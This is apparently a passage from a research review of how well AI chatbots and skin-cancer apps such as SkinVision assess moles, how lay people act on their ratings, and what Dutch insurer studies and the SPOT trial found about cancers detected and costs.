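Extra information can also mislead a model. Jiang and colleagues added the referring clinician's notes to the hospital photographs. When the notes did not suggest a diagnosis, adding them corrected about a fifth of GPT-4.1's wrong answers but made about a third of its right answers wrong. Accuracy still rose because GPT-4.1 had originally given many more wrong answers than right ones. In the Dolphin and Knowles test, details such as age, symptoms and duration improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's results on every measure but worsened Gemini 3 Flash's on every measure.

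Even one false detail may make a chatbot more likely to miss a cancer. When Bhagwat and colleagues told ChatGPT 5.2 that a patient with very light skin had very dark skin, or the reverse, it left the correct diagnosis off its list for 63 of 97 cancers, compared with 55 when they gave no skin type. A user who writes "it's probably just an age spot" might mislead the chatbot in the same way, though none of these studies tested that.

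Chatbots could reduce this problem by asking for facts that users may not think to mention. Google researchers tested this in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025). They adapted Gemini 2.5 Flash to ask for missing details, then had 130 people use both the adapted and ordinary versions for their own health questions. The adapted version asked a specific question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the ordinary one. Participants found the adapted version more helpful and better suited to their situation, but didn't clearly prefer either version for next time.

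How a chatbot asks its questions also matters. In an earlier round of interviews, only one of ten participants directly answered the chatbot's questions, which were easy to overlook in its long replies. One participant thought they were "rhetorical questions". The final design put the chatbot's answer in a separate column and left its questions in the main conversation.

Sayres and colleagues measured how people rated the conversations, not whether they got the right answer, and participants couldn't upload photographs. They also cite research in which telling models to ask clarifying questions made the models' answers worse. Still, just asking whether a mole has changed could be enough to get the user to see a doctor.

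### What the assistants say about a suspicious mole

Some assistants refuse to give a verdict, but users cannot count on this. *From ABCD to AI* reports that several newer models declined to label lesions benign or malignant, on the grounds that they should not diagnose from images. But ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Bhagwat and colleagues a list of diagnoses all 5,248 times they asked. The researchers removed any warnings around the lists before scoring them and did not keep the originals, so their results don't show how often the assistants also advised seeing a doctor.

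A chatbot's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. Gemini 3's averaged about 85% when it mistook a cancer for a harmless lesion, almost the same as when it was correct. The three models that Dolphin and Knowles tested rated their confidence in their first diagnosis at just over 4 out of 5 on average, and the rating was nearly the same for cases dermatologists found easy and those they found hard. A user who sees a doctor only when the chatbot sounds unsure would therefore not see one for many of the difficult cases.

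No published test appears to cover how the main assistants of December 2026 respond when an ordinary user uploads a photo of a suspicious mole. The nearest evidence is from late August, when *Introducing Artificial Intelligence into Surgical Practice for Cancer Care* asked four assistants to create pictures of skin cancers. Claude Sonnet 5 and Microsoft's Copilot declined, saying the pictures could mislead the public or be used for self-diagnosis. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash produced them. An assistant that declines to create a picture of a melanoma may not be as cautious about judging a photo of one.

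## How do people without medical training act on the advice?

An accurate rating is useful only if it leads to a sensible decision. Researchers have tested whether people can name the condition in a picture, whether they choose the right next step, whether they intend to follow a tool's advice, and whether they actually follow it. Doing well at one doesn't guarantee doing well at another. For example, someone may correctly suspect melanoma and still put off the appointment. Most experiments don't test whether people follow the advice, even though a cancer gets treated sooner only if the person sees a doctor sooner.

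### Naming a condition and choosing what to do

The largest experiment on naming a skin problem and choosing next steps is the Google study that Sayres and Liu describe. The participants were 2,345 Americans who had looked for information about a skin concern in the past year, according to Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026). Each participant made five assessments, for a total of 11,725, and imagined each time that the skin problem was their own. The pictures came from 127 patients of a teledermatology service, according to Lutton's *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (2026). Each case also included a medical history.

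The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. One group used web searches or other tools they already knew. Another used a prototype app that showed three to seven possible conditions, with textbook pictures and information about symptoms and treatment. The third used the same app, but a panel of dermatologists had supplied the conditions, to imitate a program that always agrees with specialists.

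| Share of assessments | Usual tools | AI's list | Dermatologists' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant offered a name | 41.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Name was correct | 7.9% | 22.8% | 36.2% |
| Name was wrong (by subtraction) | 33.4% | 39.5% | 25.6% |
| Next step was right | 60.1% | No significant change | 63.0% |

People named the condition correctly nearly three times as often with the AI's list, but the list also made them more willing to guess, and they gave wrong names more often than with their usual tools. Still, about 37% of the names they offered with the AI were right, compared with 19% in the search group. They were also more confident in their guesses.

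Comparing the group given the dermatologists' list with the group given the AI's list separates the program's mistakes from the users' difficulties. People named the condition correctly 13 percentage points more often with the dermatologists' list, which is roughly the effect of the program's errors. But even with that list, they failed to name the condition in 64% of assessments, giving no name in 38% and a wrong one in 26%. A better classifier could not have helped them, because suitable answers were already on the screen.

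Better predictions improved decisions even less. With the dermatologists' list, people chose the right next step about three percentage points more often than with their usual tools (Sayres and Liu give a slightly higher figure, 63.5%, for that group). The difference was statistically significant, but even if Google's program had matched the dermatologists perfectly, this app would have corrected only about three decisions in 100.

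Of the people who used the AI's list, 30% chose a less urgent step than a dermatologist would have, compared with 27% of the search group. The share of right choices barely changed, so the list seems to have replaced some overcautious choices with overly relaxed ones. An overly relaxed choice might not matter much for a mild rash, but it could be dangerous for a melanoma.

Sayres and Liu suggest that the effect on decisions was weak because the app described each condition in general terms, without accounting for how severe the particular case was, and was designed to leave the choice to the user. The experiment therefore shows that better predictions help little when a tool offers only names and background information. It doesn't show whether a direct instruction, such as "see a doctor within four weeks", would also have little effect. Testing that would have required another group that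 saw the same list with an instruction attached.

The cases covered skin problems in general, and answers counted as "correct" if they agreed with dermatologists. Lutton notes that the study did not account for skin tone. HCPLive (2026) reports that Sayres and Liu own stock in Google, which makes their disappointing result on next steps somewhat more credible than their good result on naming the problem.

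Web searches were a low standard for comparison. Sayres and colleagues cite an earlier study in which searching the internet led only a small fraction of people to change their diagnosis or their decision about care.

### People with their own skin problems

*Navigating Skin Concerns with AI* (Sayres, Devon-Sand and colleagues, 2025) studied 110 people who had real skin concerns, rather than people imagining that a stranger's rash was their own. For the study, Google and Stanford University worked with a Californian health plan, many of whose members rely on public insurance. Participants used the app in one of four languages and saw a clinician immediately afterwards.

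The share of people who named their condition correctly rose by 260% after they used the app, but it had been so low that most people still could not do so. Clinicians considered the app's suggestions consistent with their own assessment in 86% of cases. Participants could keep the app open during the consultation, and clinicians found it helpful in 92% of cases, partly because clinician and participant could point to the same pictures. Help during a consultation is of no use to people who rely on the app to decide whether to see a clinician.

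*Bridging the Gap Between Community, Academia, and Industry*, an interim report by Devon-Sand, Siegel and colleagues on 75 participants, also looked at decisions. The share of participants who felt able to name their condition rose from 31% to 46%, but their overall level of concern and planned next steps did not change significantly. Both Google studies therefore found a clear effect on naming the condition and little or no effect on decisions.

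The unchanged totals could hide individual changes, since they would stay the same if five people decided to see a doctor because of the app and five others decided not to. The study also had no comparison group, and everyone knew that a clinician was about to look at their skin, so they had little reason to plan carefully.

Participants relied heavily on comparing their skin with the app's example pictures. This can work for a typical-looking rash if the examples include similar skin tones and degrees of severity. But it's a poor way to judge a mole, because an early melanoma can look more like the pictures of harmless moles than like a textbook melanoma. A user could then feel reassured even though melanoma was on the app's list. Neither Google study tested this directly.

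### Explanations that persuade too well

An app that gives a verdict leaves less for the user to work out, but it creates a risk of over-reliance, or following a tool even when it is wrong. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured this among 623 people without medical training. Each participant judged whether 12 photographs, half of them of dark skin, showed a melanoma or a mole, once with an AI's answer and once without it. The researchers selected the pictures so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two.

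The AI's help raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Anyone who accepted all 12 of its answers would have scored 83.3%, so on average people rejected more of its right answers than its wrong ones. They also accepted some of its wrong answers.

Nearly all of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles, where accuracy rose by about 11 points. If half of the pictures showed melanomas, accuracy on melanomas rose by only about one point. The AI mostly reduced false alarms and hardly helped people find more cancers.

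*Artificial intelligence and skin cancer* cites a much more encouraging result, in which AI raised the share of malignancies that lay people recognised from 47.6% to 87.5%. That test used a different program, which may explain some of the difference, but it involved only 23 people, so the experiment with 623 people deserves more weight.

Xu and colleagues also varied what people saw with the AI's answer. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, some saw similar pictures with the same label, and some read an explanation written by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can interpret images. The table shows how each version changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

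| Shown with the answer | AI was right | AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. It came out best overall because the AI was right five times out of six. If people reacted in the same way to a less accurate program, its answers and written explanations would make their judgement worse once the program's accuracy fell below about 61%:

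21.1 / (13.4 + 21.1) ≈ 0.61

Some chatbots fall below that level, as GPT-5.2 did when Frederickson and colleagues asked it whether lesions were malignant. Their test used different pictures, and people might trust a tool less after seeing it make obvious mistakes, so 61% is only a rough guide.

The explanations rarely contained invented signs and more often pointed to ambiguous ones. In one case, the AI mistook an atypical but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the language model's explanation described the mole's uneven shape, colour and border. These are real warning signs, but many harmless moles have them too. A lay person who compares the explanation with the picture will find that they match, and may take this as confirmation of the diagnosis.

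Poor explanations could also be persuasive. When the AI was right, written explanations helped people more than heat maps or similar pictures did, and this advantage was clearest for explanations that dermatologists had rated as low quality. The written explanations also made people's confidence a less reliable guide to their accuracy when the AI was wrong.

Other researchers are trying to make visual explanations easier to understand. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple sketches of a lesion's visible signs helped lay people with diagnosis. But a clearer explanation may also make a wrong answer more convincing, so a fair test must include cases that the AI gets wrong.

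The 153 primary care physicians in the study resisted the AI's mistakes better than lay people did. Their task was harder because they had to suggest up to three diagnoses from a wide range of skin diseases. Without AI, their first suggestion was right only 11.5% of the time, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong answers with written explanations did not mislead experienced physicians the way they misled lay people. Medical training is a plausible reason, but Xu and colleagues caution that the two experiments are not directly comparable because the tasks were so different.

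When the AI was wrong, both lay people and physicians did worse if they saw its answer before forming their own opinion. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people commit to a judgement first reduced over-reliance. An app could easily do this by asking how worried the user is, and why, before it shows a rating. Users can also decide whether a doctor should see the spot before they open the app.

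### Do warnings help people judge the tool?

Users would be safer if they trusted a tool more when it was likely to be right and less when it was likely to be wrong. Researchers call this "trust calibration". In October 2025, Ventura and colleagues ran an online experiment with 418 British adults to test whether a better briefing improves it.

Each participant assessed 15 AI predictions about pictures taken through a dermoscope. The screen showed a melanoma score, a reliability score for the prediction and a map of the areas that had influenced the program. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, and the best estimates earned a small bonus.

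The researchers had randomly given each participant one of five briefings. One group saw no examples. Three other groups saw either two confident predictions, two uncertain ones or one of each. The last group saw one of each and was also warned that small changes to a photograph can greatly alter the result.

Only this last group's ratings of individual cases differed reliably from those of the group without examples. Surprisingly, people who had learned about the program's weakness trusted its predictions more, giving an average rating of about 73 out of 100 compared with 67. Frankness about a weakness may make a system seem more trustworthy, but the warning may not have caused the difference. People who saw the same kinds of example without the warning gave an average rating of about 71, and chance could explain the gap between their rating and that of the warned group.

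Higher trust is an improvement only if people previously trusted the program too little. Ventura and colleagues compared the ratings with six measures of the program's performance. The limitation warning significantly affected how closely trust matched performance on three of the six measures, and how closely estimated accuracy matched it on four. On a general questionnaire about trust in the system, the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for traits such as how readily people trust technology. A warning therefore does not reliably make users suitably cautious.

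The researchers also found no evidence that calibration improved with practice over the 15 cases, though their statistical models of change over time were too unstable to settle the matter. Participants were never told which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. Home use is similar in this respect, because someone who gets a low rating and doesn't see a doctor usually has no biopsy result to check it against. People may therefore become familiar with an app over years of use without learning when it is wrong.

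The set of 15 cases that people happened to see explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust ratings were, compared with 3% for the briefing. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were, but much of the difference may be arithmetic. If everyone gives a trust rating of around 70, those who see a set with many errors will be badly calibrated even if they notice nothing. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which suggests that people adjusted their trust very little.

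### Adding a dermatologist

A dermatologist's involvement raised trust more than any of these briefings did. In *Effect Of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients’ Trust* (Swain, Masic and colleagues, 2026), 879 Dutch adults each read four imaginary results from a skin-cancer app. One high-risk and one low-risk result came from AI alone, and one of each came from AI with a teledermatologist. The researchers asked about half of the participants to imagine being worried about the spot, and the rest to imagine being merely curious.

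Trust averaged 65.7 out of 100 for AI alone and 76.9 with a teledermatologist. The odds that people intended to follow the advice were 1.7 times higher when a specialist was involved. If 60% of people intended to follow advice from AI alone, for example, that increase in odds would raise the figure to only about 72%.

The risk rating affected people's intention to follow the advice more than its source did. The odds of intending to follow it were 2.9 times higher for a high-risk result than for a low-risk one, and the effect was stronger among people who imagined being worried. People seem more willing to accept advice to see a doctor than advice that they don't need one. This makes false reassurance less likely, but an app would also prevent fewer needless visits than it would if everyone followed its advice.

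The experiment measured how much people trusted the advice but could not show whether they trusted it at the right times. In real use, remote specialists change some of the software's ratings, so some extra trust is probably justified. But if a specialist also misses a melanoma, the patient may be less likely to see a doctor than if the software alone had missed it.

The participants belonged to a hospital's patient panel, their average age was 62.5, and about one in five had already had skin cancer, so they were not typical app users. Only a third of the panel took part. People with such close ties to a hospital may value a dermatologist's opinion more than others do.

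### Would a low rating keep people at home?

The most direct evidence on whether people would skip a GP visit after a low-risk rating comes from the Dutch primary-care pilot *Artificial intelligence in mobile health for skin cancer diagnostics at home*, which SkinVision funded but did not design or analyse. In 2021 and 2022, 50 patients who had already contacted one of three GP practices about a suspicious lesion used SkinVision's app before the GP examined them. They then answered a questionnaire about whether the app's rating affected their need for the visit.

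Of the 28 patients who had a harmless lesion and a low rating, 15 (54%) said they would cancel their GP visit. With so few patients, the true share could be from about 35% to 70%. The app gave a mistaken low rating to only one patient. That patient had an actinic keratosis and said they would still see the GP. One case cannot show whether people generally ignore mistaken low ratings.

Marlies Wakkee's slides for a Dutch skin conference, *Kunnen we AI inzetten voor het beoordelen van verdachte huidafwijkingen* (Wakkee, 2025), present the result as a potential 54% reduction in consultations for harmless lesions. That figure is too high, even if everyone who said they would cancel did so, because it leaves out the seven of the 35 harmless lesions that the app rated as high risk. The 15 cancellations would be 43% of all visits for harmless lesions.

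Many patients also struggled with the app. Only 22 of the 50 used it successfully on their own, while 24 needed help from a researcher, friend or relative. In the other four cases, even the researcher could not get a rating, because hair covered the lesion or the lesion had too little pigment. Most patients who needed help had a lesion in an awkward place. Researchers helped 18 of the 19 patients who took part at a GP practice but only two of the 31 who took part at home. People who found technology difficult often chose the practice, so the home results probably overstate how easy the app is for people in general.

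Advice can change what someone does about a lesion without changing what they think it is. After seeing the app's rating, the GPs never revised a diagnosis, but they changed the treatment plan for five patients. In one of these cases, the GP referred a patient whose lesion a dermatologist then diagnosed as premalignant. In another, the GP cut out a harmless warty growth.

### Intentions and actual behaviour

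Patients in the pilot took no risk by saying they would stay at home, because their GP was about to examine them anyway. Someone who actually cancels an appointment has to live with the possibility that the app is wrong. Doubts may return a week later, especially if the spot still itches or a partner keeps mentioning it. Some patients may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers acknowledge that their presence may have influenced how patients behaved.

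The error could go in either direction. People who said they would still see the GP might skip the visit after a low rating when they are at home and busy. One patient declined to take part in the study because they had already used the app on their own, received a low rating and no longer saw a reason to visit the GP. This case shows that a low rating can keep someone from seeing the GP, but not how often this happens.

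Insurance records give reason to doubt that low-risk ratings keep many people from seeing a doctor. Smak Gregoor and colleagues found that people who had received only low-risk ratings had about twice the odds of an insurance claim for a mole or other benign growth as similar people without the app. This doesn't prove that they ignored the ratings, since people who worry about their skin are more likely both to download an app and to visit a doctor.

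A randomised trial avoids that problem. In the Dutch trial of SkinVision's app that MDedge describes, people with free access to the app were more likely to see a doctor about a harmless lesion than people without it. That comparison includes users who got high-risk ratings, so it doesn't show what people did after a low-risk one.

An earlier trial, *Effect of a Skin Self-monitoring Smartphone Application on Time to Physician Consultation* (Walter, Pannebakker and colleagues, 2020), tested an app that only gave people monthly reminders to check their skin. Among 238 people at increased risk of melanoma, the app made no significant difference to how often they consulted their family doctor about their skin. This result may not apply to AI apps, because a reminder is less forceful than a high-risk rating.

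Wakkee's team is now studying what people do after a rating. Her slides from December 2025 describe a project that offers an AI app to people who want to see their GP about a suspicious lesion, to see whether this reduces demand for appointments. At the time, the team was still recruiting GP practices. According to MDedge, Wakkee said at a 2026 congress in Prague that a follow-up on actual behaviour was under way. No results appear to have been published by early December 2026.

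To judge whether staying at home was safe, the researchers will also need to follow up the lesions of people who cancel. Missed melanomas are rare, so judging safety will take far more than 50 patients.

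## Do more cancers get found when the public is given an app?

Giving the public an app may lead to a few more cancers being found, but nobody has shown this convincingly. In two large Dutch studies, health insurers offered their clients SkinVision's app for free. In the first, users had more claims for skin cancer than similar non-users. In the second, a randomised trial, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance. In both studies, doctors treated clearly more harmless lesions among people with the app.

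### More claims of almost every kind

Smak Gregoor and colleagues compared the 18,960 users insured by CZ with 56,880 CZ clients who had not used the app. They matched each user to three non-users of the same sex and socio-economic status, with a similar age, a similar number of other illnesses and the same history of skin cancer or premalignant lesions. In 88% of cases the match also lived in the same area. They then counted how many people in each group had a dermatology claim in 2019.

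| People with a claim for | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| Premalignant lesion | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Either of these | 6.0% | 4.6% |
| Mole | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Other benign growth | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Either of these benign kinds | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| Unrelated skin problem | 5.3% | 4.9% |

Per 1,000 people, about 14 more users than non-users had a claim for cancer or a premalignant lesion, and 42 more had a claim for something benign. Hospital dermatologists also cut out more benign lesions from users (20 per 1,000, compared with 5 per 1,000 non-users) and more cancers or premalignant lesions (35 compared with 20). About half of the extra hospital surgery therefore removed something harmless. GPs carried out 41 extra biopsies and excisions per 1,000 users, but the insurance records don't show what they removed.

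### Why worried users could produce the same pattern

As with the cancer counts that makers advertise, some of these users would have seen a doctor anyway. Their cancers are still recorded as found in app users, even if the app made no difference. Matching cannot prevent this, because insurance data don't show whether a 50-year-old woman has a new spot.

The way people entered the study made the problem worse. Smak Gregoor (2025), in *AI en apps voor het herkennen van huidkanker in de praktijk*, shows that 24,689 of the 47,879 people who installed the app never used it, and another 2,413 tried but got no rating. The study left out both groups, so the users it counted had found something to photograph, while most of the non-users in the comparison group had no particular reason to check their skin.

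Smak Gregoor and colleagues checked for one kind of bias by counting claims that a mole app should not affect, such as claims for varicose veins. The two groups had almost equal numbers of these claims. So app users were not simply people who see a dermatologist about every skin complaint, but they could still have been unusually worried about spots.

The extra cancers were concentrated among users who had received at least one high-risk rating. Of these users, 6.3% had a cancer claim, compared with 4.1% of their matched non-users. Among people who received only low ratings, the figures were 2.8% and 2.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. This pattern would appear if the app's warnings sent people to the doctor, but also if the app merely flagged cancers that people were about to show a doctor anyway.

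The benign claims are a clearer sign of worry because they were also more common among people with only low ratings, who never got a warning from the app.

### The price of each extra case

Dermatology care cost an average of €64.97 per user that year and €43.09 per non-user. After adding the price of the app, Smak Gregoor and colleagues calculated a cost of €2,567 for each additional person found to have a cancer or premalignant lesion. About €724 of this paid for diagnosing and treating the additional cases. They attribute the other €1,843 to benign lesions, but their formula also includes the price of the app in that amount.

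The researchers estimated that even a perfectly accurate app would cost €1,119 per additional cancer found, because treating those cancers costs money. For comparison, they cite about €4,100 per extra cancer for an Australian awareness campaign and €2,300 per cancer or premalignant lesion for full-body examinations by American dermatologists. It means little that the actual app's cost falls between these two figures, because they come from different health systems.

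A bigger problem is that the €2,567 figure is based on the assumption that all 14 extra cases per 1,000 users were found because of the app. If half of them would have been found anyway and the extra spending stayed the same, the cost per case would double. But worried people probably also accounted for some of the extra spending, so the true figure could be higher or lower. The calculation also omits ordinary GP appointments, which the insurer did not record separately. These appointments are probably the most common result of a false alarm.

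### The SPOT trial

Random allocation solves the problem of worried users, because it should put about the same proportion of worried people in each group. Wakkee and her colleagues used it in the SPOT trial. They invited about 226,000 adults insured by DSW, a non-profit insurer in the Rotterdam region, and recruited 19,009 between August and December 2021. Participants needed an email address, an internet connection and a suitable smartphone.

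The researchers randomly assigned participants in a 3:2 ratio. The larger group, 11,473 people, could use SkinVision's app free for a year. The other 7,536 received usual care and advice to see their GP about any worrying lesion. The trial was unblinded, so everyone knew which group they were in. This could have affected who went to a doctor, but it is unlikely to have influenced what pathologists saw under the microscope.

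The trial's entry in the Dutch research register, Onderzoek met Mensen, lists the main outcomes as skin cancers in the national pathology database, claims for benign growths, and claims for cancers and premalignant lesions. The researchers also planned to compare surgery, other dermatology care and costs. They predicted that the app group would have more cancer diagnoses and fewer claims for benign growths.

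The first-year results appeared in a preprint, *The impact of a SmartPhone applicatiOn for skin cancer risk assessmenT*. SkinVision and DSW paid for the trial, but according to the preprint, the investigators initiated and designed it. The funding gives little reason to doubt the results, because they are unlikely to be what a company would have hoped for.

The table converts the results to people per 1,000. The melanoma figures come from MDedge, and the combined figures for cancer and premalignant claims come from slides that Wakkee presented in December 2025. The 95% intervals in these two rows are approximate and were calculated from the published figures.

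| Within 12 months, per 1,000 people | Offered the app | Usual care | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any skin cancer | 26.6 | 22.7 | 4 more (0.7 fewer to 8.5 more) |
| Melanoma | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.5 fewer (2 fewer to 1 more) |
| Claim for cancer or premalignant lesion | 71 | 66 | 5 more (2 fewer to 12 more) |
| Claim for benign lesion | 39 | 26 | 12 more (7 to 17 more) |

Only the increase in benign claims was statistically significant, and the researchers had predicted a decrease. The app group also had more surgery, and its care cost an average of €63 per person, compared with €47 in the control group. Wakkee told a congress in Prague that the team had been "a bit flabbergasted" to find no clear increase in cancer diagnoses.

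If the four extra cancers found per 1,000 people reflect a real difference, the extra €16 per person works out at about €4,000 per extra cancer found. At the upper end of the interval, the cost would be about €1,900. At the lower end, the extra spending would not have led to any more cancers being found.

Small changes in counting noticeably change the result. The preprint reports 305 people with skin cancer in the app group and 171 in the control group, a difference of about four per 1,000. Wakkee's slides report 304 and 180, a difference of fewer than three per 1,000. In the slides, the largest increase was in squamous cell carcinoma, with 52 patients in the app group and 21 in the control group, or about 1.7 more per 1,000. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Basal cell carcinoma was about equally common in the two groups.

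### Could the trial have missed a benefit?

The trial compared people who were offered the app with people who were not, regardless of whether they used it. This keeps the groups comparable but understates any effect on those who used the app. If half of the app group used it and it raised the number of cancers found among them by 30%, roughly the increase in the CZ study, about 15% more cancers would be found in the whole group, or 3.4 extra per 1,000 people. The trial found 3.9 extra per 1,000, a result compatible with a real benefit of that size but also with no benefit.

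The benign claims fit the CZ study less well. If half of the app group used the app, the CZ figures would predict about 21 extra people with benign claims per 1,000, but the trial found 12, and the upper end of its interval was 17. Most likely, worried users inflated the CZ figure, but the two insurers' clients may also differ, and fewer than half of the app group may have used the app.

Wakkee mainly attributes the missing benefit to an unusually motivated control group. In her slides, 6.6% of the control group had a claim for a cancer or premalignant lesion, compared with 2.5% of the 207,090 people who did not take part. The trial did not give the controls the app, so something else must explain this gap. The invitation may have prompted people to get a suspicious spot checked, which Wakkee calls "activation bias". People who already had such a spot may also have been more likely to sign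 up. Participants may also have been older, and the comparison does not adjust for age.

The first two explanations would both make it harder for the app to show a benefit. If the control group was full of people who were about to see a doctor, few undiagnosed cancers were left for the app to find. The app might add more in an ordinary population, where nobody has just received a letter about skin cancer. But if the letter alone prompted people to see their GP, the trial in effect compared an app with a cheaper reminder.

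The CZ result is also less convincing because people who volunteered for a skin-app study had far more skin cancer care than non-participants, even when they did not get the app. CZ's users had volunteered in much the same way, and the researchers compared them with people who had not.

Only about 55 participants had a melanoma, too few to show whether the app changed how many were found. The interval ranges from about two-thirds fewer melanomas found in the app group than in the control group to roughly a third more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% rise, from 3 to 3.75 per 1,000, a trial would need roughly 94,000 people in each group, about ten times as many participants as SPOT had.

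### Why the trial says nothing about deaths

Finding a melanoma saves a life only if the patient would otherwise have died of it. According to Wakkee's slides, the median thickness of melanomas in SPOT was 0.5 mm in the app group and 0.65 mm in the control group, and about three-quarters in each group were no thicker than 0.8 mm. Most patients with such thin tumours survive, so even a much larger trial would record few deaths within a year. The app group's melanomas were thinner, as one would hope, but a difference of that size often arises by chance with so few cases.

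A more practical measure is how many melanomas doctors find late. The European Academy of Dermatology and Venereology's *Towards earlier detection of skin cancer in Europe* (2023) suggests judging a screening study by whether it reduces, after the first round, the proportion of melanomas that are thicker than 2 mm or have reached the lymph nodes. SPOT probably had too few of these to compare. The US Preventive Services Task Force considers the evidence insufficient to weigh benefits against harms even for full skin examinations by clinicians.

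Longer follow-up of SPOT could help, but the control group received the app after the first year. Later results therefore compare people offered it early with people offered it a year later, and cannot show what happens to people who never get it. The researchers planned to follow both groups for another two years and count the melanomas the app had missed, which would help answer one of the main safety questions about low-risk ratings.

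On that timetable, follow-up should have ended around the end of 2025. As of early December 2026, the team did not appear to have published the first-year results in a journal or any later results.

### False alarms and overdiagnosis

A doctor can correct a false alarm by examining the lesion or, if necessary, sending it for histology. These checks cannot correct overdiagnosis, because the lesion really is a cancer or premalignant lesion, and histology cannot show whether it would ever have harmed the patient.

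Researchers often fail to distinguish overdiagnosis from false alarms. For example, Swain and colleagues describe the CZ results as a sign of "population-level overdiagnosis", partly because benign claims had tripled or quadrupled. But a benign mole that a doctor removes is not an overdiagnosed cancer. It may result from a false alarm, and even then the app is not always responsible, since people who received only low ratings also had benign claims.

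Benign claims are therefore a rough measure of unnecessary care. The CZ study's count is too high if it includes visits that people would have made without the app. It also misses people whose GP looked at the spot and sent them home, which makes the count too low. SPOT addresses the first problem because its control group shows how many benign claims to expect without the app. Its figure of 12 extra people per 1,000 is the best available estimate of how much specialist care for harmless lesions results from offering an app.

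Neither study can measure overdiagnosis. Some of the extra cases in the CZ study may well be overdiagnosed, because about a third of the additional claims were for premalignant lesions. Smak Gregoor and colleagues say that early detection of actinic keratosis, a premalignant lesion, matters less clinically. They had no data on the type or stage of the cancers. The average cancer claim cost more for users (€613) than for non-users (€520), which does not suggest that users' cancers were trivial. But costs also depend on the doctor's choice of treatment.

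Researchers can estimate overdiagnosis by offering the app to only one of two groups and following both for many years. If the app leads to earlier diagnoses, its group will have more diagnosed cancers at first, and the other group will gradually catch up as its cancers become noticeable. If the other group never catches up, the remaining difference is probably overdiagnosis. SPOT cannot provide this long-term comparison because its control group got the app after a year. A small excess of thin melanomas in the first year could mean either that the app caught them before they grew thicker or that it found cancers that would have stayed harmless.

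### Offering the app only to people at high risk

Both research teams think apps might do more good if insurers or health services offered them only to people at high risk. Smak Gregoor and colleagues mention people with a personal or family history of skin cancer, transplant recipients, and people in places where skin cancer is common, such as Australia.

Part of the argument is that, in a high-risk group, the app could find more extra cancers for each extra person with a benign claim. If the group had five times as many cancers as the SPOT participants, and the app increased diagnoses by the same proportion, about 17%, it would find about 20 extra cancers per 1,000 people instead of 4. If the number of extra people with benign claims stayed at 12 per 1,000, there would be fewer of them than extra cancers, whereas in SPOT there were three for every extra cancer.

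Both assumptions are doubtful. People at high risk often have many unusual moles, and SkinVision itself has said that unusual lesions can affect specificity. Many of these people also see a dermatologist regularly, so they may have fewer undiagnosed cancers for the app to find.

The only direct evidence from the CZ study is against targeting the app at people at higher risk. Among the 885 users who had previously had a skin cancer or premalignant lesion, the odds of a cancer claim were 17% lower than among similar non-users (95% interval 3% to 29% lower). Claims for premalignant lesions, moles and other benign growths were about equally common in both groups.

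The people who chose the app may have been seeing dermatologists less often to begin with. This seems more likely than the worrying possibility that the app wrongly reassured them and they then stayed away from the doctor, because they also had 27% lower odds of a claim for unrelated skin problems, which false reassurance about a mole would not explain. Patients still having check-ups after a recent cancer may have had little use for an app, and those check-ups may have counted as cancer claims among the non-users. The finding doesn't prove that the app harms people with previous skin cancer, but it doesn't support the idea that they benefit most.

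An alternative is to offer the app to people who already have a worrying spot, whatever their general risk. The Belgian cost model by Meertens and colleagues, based on patients with such spots, is discouraging. Besides detecting fewer melanomas than usual care, the app route found 59% of basal cell carcinomas, compared with 91%, and 71% of squamous cell carcinomas, compared with 92%. It was slightly cheaper for each type of cancer. For melanoma, the model put the cost at €419 with the app and €536 without it. The saving for each melanoma that the app route failed to detect was therefore:

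(536 − 419) / (0.874 − 0.601) ≈ €430

The Dutch figure of €2,567 is the cost of finding one additional case. The Belgian figure of €430 is the amount a health service saves when one fewer case is found. Both results can be right because they concern different people. Most CZ clients had no appointment, so an app could only add to their care. The patients in Ghent had already reached a dermatology department, and using an app to screen them first could have prevented some of them from being seen there.

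ICT&health's *AI-huidcheck beschikbaar voor bijna 3.000 huisartsen* reports that nearly 3,000 Dutch GPs can already add SkinVision's check to their practice software, before the results of Wakkee's study of this use are out.

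## Does photographing moles over time help?

Photographs taken over time can show whether a mole has changed, which a rating based on one photograph doesn't take into account. Doctors who monitor high-risk patients find some melanomas this way. But no published trial has shown that people who photograph their own skin without a specialist's help find melanomas earlier. In one randomised trial, people who checked themselves with a phone and a magnifying lens missed more cancers than people who simply looked.

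### Why change matters, and why it misleads

Early melanomas can look harmless even to specialists. *New Trends in Dermoscopy to Minimize the Risk of Missing Melanoma* describes 63 melanomas that doctors found by comparing dermoscopy images over time. Of these, 56 showed no evidence of melanoma by the standard dermoscopic signs, so a doctor with only one image would have had little reason to remove them. In a German clinic study, *Comparison of Extended Skin Cancer Screening Using a Three-Step Advanced Imaging Programme*, doctors removed five lesions mainly because whole-body photographs showed a change. Two were invasive melanomas and one was a melanoma in situ, which has not grown beyond the skin's outermost layer.

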